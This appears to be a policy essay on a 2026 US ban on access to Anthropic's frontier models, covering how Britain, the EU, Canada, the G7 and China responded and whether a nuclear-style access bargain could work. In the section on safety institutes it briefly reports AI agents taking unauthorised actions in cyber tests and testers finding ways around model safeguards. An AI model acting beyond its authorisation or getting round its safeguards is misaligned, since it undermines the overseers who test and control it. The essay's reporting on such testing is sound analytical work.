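Keir Starmer's government spent the following weekend asking the White House to exempt Britain, according to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*. A source told the Telegraph there was "zero chance" of an exemption. City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban* reports that US officials thought any relaxation was more likely to apply globally. The relaxation on June 30 did apply globally. The British government said much less in public. On June 16 a minister told the House of Lords that the government was in touch with Washington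 and that American export decisions were not for her to discuss, according to Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said nobody had done anything wrong but blamed "over-reliance on certain models" and called on countries to diversify, as Bloomberg's *Carney Says Anthropic Ban Shows Risk of Relying on Big AI Models* (2026) reported. The European Commission said such measures should not discriminate against partners, according to APA's *EU-Kommission prüft Folgen von KI-Beschränkung für Anthropic* (2026). The next day its vice-president for technology, Henna Virkkunen, described Europe as "an economic opportunity, not a security risk", according to Xinhua's *EU official says Europe not security risk after U.S. AI access cut* (2026).

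French President Emmanuel Macron hosted that year's G7 summit, which opened in Evian on June 15. He welcomed Washington's recognition that frontier models could be dangerous but called the ban a "strictly nationalist" reaction, Newsday (2026) reported. He also argued that nobody would buy American AI if they feared losing it at any moment, according to Stargardter (2026) in *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*.

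On June 2, Anthropic added partners to Project Glasswing, including organisations from Japan and India. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, attended the G7 summit's lunch with AI executives, and India was a guest at the summit. *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7* (Bitter, 2026) notes that the executives present included the chief executive of a leading AI company from each G7 country and one from India. Bitter reads the guest list as a sign that the other members did not want to depend on the United States.

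On the summit's first evening, allied representatives had asked Lutnick about a "trusted partners" scheme that would let approved countries or companies use the most advanced American models, according to The Next Web's *G7 leaders weigh a 'trusted partners' route to America's top AI models*. Macron expected progress within weeks. In the more modest written commitments that Bitter quotes, leaders agreed to share data and impartial evaluations of AI models, use common assessment methods, and exchange information through an existing group of cyber experts. Sharing evaluation methods does not require governments to give one another access to the models.

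The controls ended 13 days after the summit, but the timing is weak evidence that allied pressure worked. American companies had also been lobbying, and Lutnick's letter tied the withdrawal to commitments by Anthropic, not to anything an ally had offered. Allies seem mostly to have benefited from a deal between an American company and its own government.

### What the safety institutes and cyber agencies got

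Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) had unusually good access to frontier models before June. In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI voluntarily gave models, documentation, unreleased tools and details of their safeguards to AISI and its American counterpart, according to the law firm Burges Salmon. The minister told the Lords that AISI was one of a handful of organisations to test both Fable 5 and Mythos 5 before their release. A member of the House said that AISI had found ways around the safeguards and that Anthropic had released the model anyway. The member wanted AISI to have the legal power to delay such launches. The minister neither confirmed nor denied that AISI had found ways around the safeguards.

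By August, AISI had documented agents running on Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol taking unauthorised actions in cyber tests, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026). But Anthropic did not let AISI test the next version, Mythos 5.1, before its release on September 1. Similar American organisations did get access, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*.

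The White House had asked American developers not to give AISI their unreleased models. According to the Russian newspaper Kommersant, the administration's reason was that the developers are American and the United States should test their systems first. Kommersant dates the decision to late September and treats Anthropic's refusal as a result of it, but Mythos 5.1 had already been released by then. Either officials made the request earlier or Anthropic withheld the model before anyone asked.

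The administration dropped the request in October, according to a Telegraph report cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, called this a big win for Britain and reported that the British government was preparing to push for international regulation. Developers may now share their models with AISI again but don't have to. Britain's AI minister has not ruled out making tests compulsory. A British law could keep an untested model off the British market, but Washington could still refuse to allow the test.

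The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, started with much less. In the spring, euro-area finance ministers and the European Central Bank demanded access to Mythos after learning that it had found flaws in systems that European banks and governments use, The Next Web reported. Anthropic met the Commission on May 29 and offered ENISA access, according to Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model*. The two sides still had to agree on security terms, including how much access Anthropic would have to EU systems when European bodies used the model, according to heise online's *Anthropic opens Mythos*. The June order came two weeks after the meeting.

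ENISA got access to Mythos 5 in September, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026). The order explains only part of that delay, because it lasted 18 days and the security terms were unsettled before it began. The Commission confirmed the access on September 10, 93 days after Anthropic gave the model to its first partners. Fifty-five days after the confirmation, Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro, which performed about as well in AISI's hacking simulations. The delay therefore took up more than 60 percent of the time in which Mythos 5 could do something for ENISA that a downloaded model could not. ENISA also did not get Mythos 5.1, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*.

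Newman (2026), in *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model*, reports that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, had another supplier in OpenAI, which had already given it access to GPT-5.6-Cyber and later added GPT-6 Astra.

The Commission also has a legal route to access. Before the June order, its spokesperson said the Commission would ensure it got access to Mythos if needed once its AI Office's powers took effect in August, according to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*. Those powers work against a reluctant company. But if an American order forbade the same access, the company would have to break one government's law or stop selling in Europe.

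### Who counts as a trusted partner?

The United States has a "trusted partner" programme that lets companies use the most advanced models before the public can. But nobody outside the administration seemed to know how to join it, according to The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist*. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, warns that decisions about access are quietly moving out of open politics. Secrecy makes access more useful as a reward, because officials need not explain why they accepted one applicant and not another, but it also weakens the incentive for other governments to cooperate, because they can't try to meet conditions they don't know.

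Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) reported that the EU and several European governments joined Pax Silica in late June, while Washington was still restricting their access to frontier models. Pax Silica is an American-led effort to secure supplies of chips and critical minerals. An executive at the Canadian AI company Cohere told Axios that governments had decided to work with the American system where they could and "build around what we can't".

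In November the United States and several Pax Silica partners agreed to protect AI technology and supply chains from risks involving China. EconoTimes' *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord* counts eight partners, and Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* counts nine. Five working groups will coordinate the effort, and the agreement imposes no immediate trade restrictions. Europe would probably have had a stronger bargaining position in June if it had made its own signature conditional on a promise about access to models.

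### Washington and Beijing

American and Chinese officials held their first government talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, where China objected to American restrictions on its AI industry. That November, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in Lima that humans should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. This was easier to agree on than access to AI, because neither country had to give up any technology.

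Export controls became an explicit part of the bargaining between the United States and China after Trump and Xi met in Busan in October 2025. The United States agreed to a one-year suspension of a rule that extended its restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed Chinese firms. China suspended rare-earth controls it had announced that month. Those measures dealt with technology and materials generally rather than with AI models.

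The United States and China planned a new AI dialogue for 2026, but it had not yet taken place by July 22. Li (2026), in *US-China AI rivalry, part 2*, called it a sign of a changing rivalry more than of easing tensions, with both governments tightening control over frontier AI. The American distillation accusations of September, China's draft catalogue and the American rule on remote access to chips all fit that description.

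The United States and China would find it hard to trade model access even if both wanted to. OpenAI and Anthropic already refuse to serve China, so if the United States lifted a control on their models, Chinese users would gain nothing unless the companies also changed their policies. China would presumably ask for chips instead. In return, it could offer to check open-weight models for dangerous hacking abilities before licensing their release, which would also protect Chinese banks and power stations. China's commerce ministry spokesperson said in October that the country wanted to work with others against the risks of AI technology spreading or escaping control, according to CCTV News.

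An agreement would be difficult because each government would have to trust the other's tests. Countries outside it might also object, because they could lose open models they use for ordinary purposes.

### What poorer countries are offered

Through its World AI Cooperation Organization, China can reward countries that join. The October statement promised members "more convenience and support" for the technology exports they need to build capacity, share technology and write rules together. It did not specify which licences would become easier to get or how quickly.

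Membership would make little difference to a ministry in Lusaka that uses a Chinese model over an API or downloads an open one, because the draft already leaves API access and published models outside its controls. It could matter if the ministry wanted to run an unpublished model on its own computers, or wanted Chinese engineers to teach its staff how to adapt one. The promise would be worth much more if China said whether it covered these stronger forms of access.

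The United States mainly offers to sell its AI to other countries. By July the American AI Exports Program had received 78 proposals, which officials said exceeded expectations, though former Commerce officials had expected far more. *What the American AI Exports Program Means for Europe* (2026), from the Berlin think tank GPPi, describes the programme as still in its inception phase a year after its announcement. According to the Atlantic Council, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, also announced a "national champions" initiative at the 2026 AI summit in India to include partner countries' leading AI companies in the programme. This initiative suits India, which has such companies, better than it suits Malawi.

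Many countries have no part in making the rules. In 2024 the UN's advisory body on AI found that, of seven international AI initiatives outside the UN, seven countries belonged to all and 118, mostly in the global South, belonged to none. A G7 list of trusted partners would be another group with limited membership. In July 2024 the General Assembly adopted a Chinese-sponsored resolution that called for a "non-discriminatory business environment" for AI. Such resolutions aren't binding, so a country that lost access in June 2026 could cite this one but couldn't enforce it.

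Recent declarations deal more with safety than with access. On November 9, 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The United States and China did not sign. The signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common risk limits, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). A signatory could receive an alert about a model its own researchers were not allowed to use.

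Two weeks later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). Independent overseers would need access to the models they check, but their access would not entitle a hospital or university to use those models.

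### Could a nuclear-style bargain work?

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, promised access to peaceful nuclear technology. Countries without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them and, under Article III, to let the International Atomic Energy Agency check that they keep their nuclear material for peaceful purposes. In return, Article IV recognises their "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and commits members to the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information. The five countries that had tested a weapon before 1967 kept their arsenals but promised in Article VI to negotiate disarmament.

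A similar bargain for AI might give countries dependable access to frontier models if they accepted checks on how they used the models. How well it worked would depend on what the countries received.

| | Nuclear material | Hosted AI model | Copied model weights | AI chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can an inspector account for it? | Yes, by weighing and sampling | Yes, from records of requests | Hardly, since a copy leaves the original in place | Yes, by counting |
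| What can the supplier do later? | Refuse more fuel | End access at once | Nothing | Refuse new chips and repairs |
| What separates peaceful from hostile use? | Mainly how enriched the uranium is | Filters and checks on users | Safeguards that the holder can remove | The work people run on them |

Copied model weights are the hardest thing to fit into nuclear-style inspections. The International Atomic Energy Agency treats 8 kilograms of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235, as roughly enough for a bomb, and aims to detect the loss of that much unirradiated material within a month. Someone with a 10-gigabit-per-second connection could copy the 1,400 gigabytes of Kimi K3 in about 19 minutes, and an inspector would find nothing missing because the original files would still be there.

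Peaceful and military uses are harder to separate for AI models than for nuclear technology. Most power reactors run on uranium enriched to 3 to 5 percent, which can't be made into a bomb without much more enrichment in large plants. A user who gets around Fable's filters doesn't need such a plant to misuse the model. A defender looking for a flaw in a bank's software also asks much the same questions as an attacker.

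Access to a hosted model suits diplomatic agreements better than access to a reactor in one respect, because the supplier can stop misuse after delivery. Anthropic, for example, could close an account the day it found misuse. Canada gave India a research reactor for peaceful purposes in the 1950s, and India, which had never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, used plutonium from the reactor in a nuclear test in 1974. Canada ended its nuclear cooperation with India but could not get the plutonium back.

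But the company or government that supplies a hosted model also holds the records, so customers would have to trust their supplier to act as inspector too. An independent body could check disputed cases without giving the supplier's government every customer's questions. The agreement could also require notice before a cut-off. The nuclear treaty requires three months' notice for withdrawal, which would be enough time for most businesses to change models. Washington would surely demand an exception for emergencies, and the agreement's value would depend on who decided what counted as an emergency.

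A division between countries with and without the technology would not last either, because open-weight models catch up with the frontier within months, whereas nuclear weapons spread slowly. Countries would have little reason to accept permanent inspections in exchange for a model they could soon download, though they might accept them for a steady supply of new models or chips.

### Minerals, energy and joint action

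The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, published an article on how countries that can't compete at the frontier of AI might gain influence over it. AI depends on chips, data centres, minerals and electricity, so countries that supply these can ask for a share of the technology in return. Australia, for example, has minerals and could produce a great deal of renewable energy. The article also recommends that such countries act together and seek a global AI treaty that shares the gains.

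Britain's government has a similar strategy. The minister told the Lords that sovereignty meant bringing to the table "technologies that no one else can live without", and described AI hardware as one of the most promising. Chatham House sees a niche in the supply chain as one option for middle powers, according to The New World's *What happens if America shuts off your AI?*. They could also accept dependence on Washington or Beijing in exchange for access and protection, form alliances with one another, or combine all three approaches.

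The main objection is that most of this leverage is slow. A mine often takes more than ten years to open, and withholding minerals doesn't stop chips that are already running. The June order gave Anthropic hours to comply, so a threat to withhold lithium next year would not have helped a German company that Friday evening.

Limits on mineral exports can put pressure on other countries quickly when one country controls a step that nobody else can replace. China refines about 90 percent of the world's rare earths. When it began requiring export licences for seven of them in April 2025, some foreign carmakers had to stop production within weeks. Australia mines rare earths but refines far less, so it could exert much less pressure alone. The Netherlands is in a stronger position because the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. But those machines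 contain American parts, so Washington could retaliate.

Joint action would give smaller suppliers more influence, but each can gain by making a separate deal. Britain first responded to the June order by asking for its own exemption. If Washington had agreed, Britain would have had less reason to help Canada or France get one.
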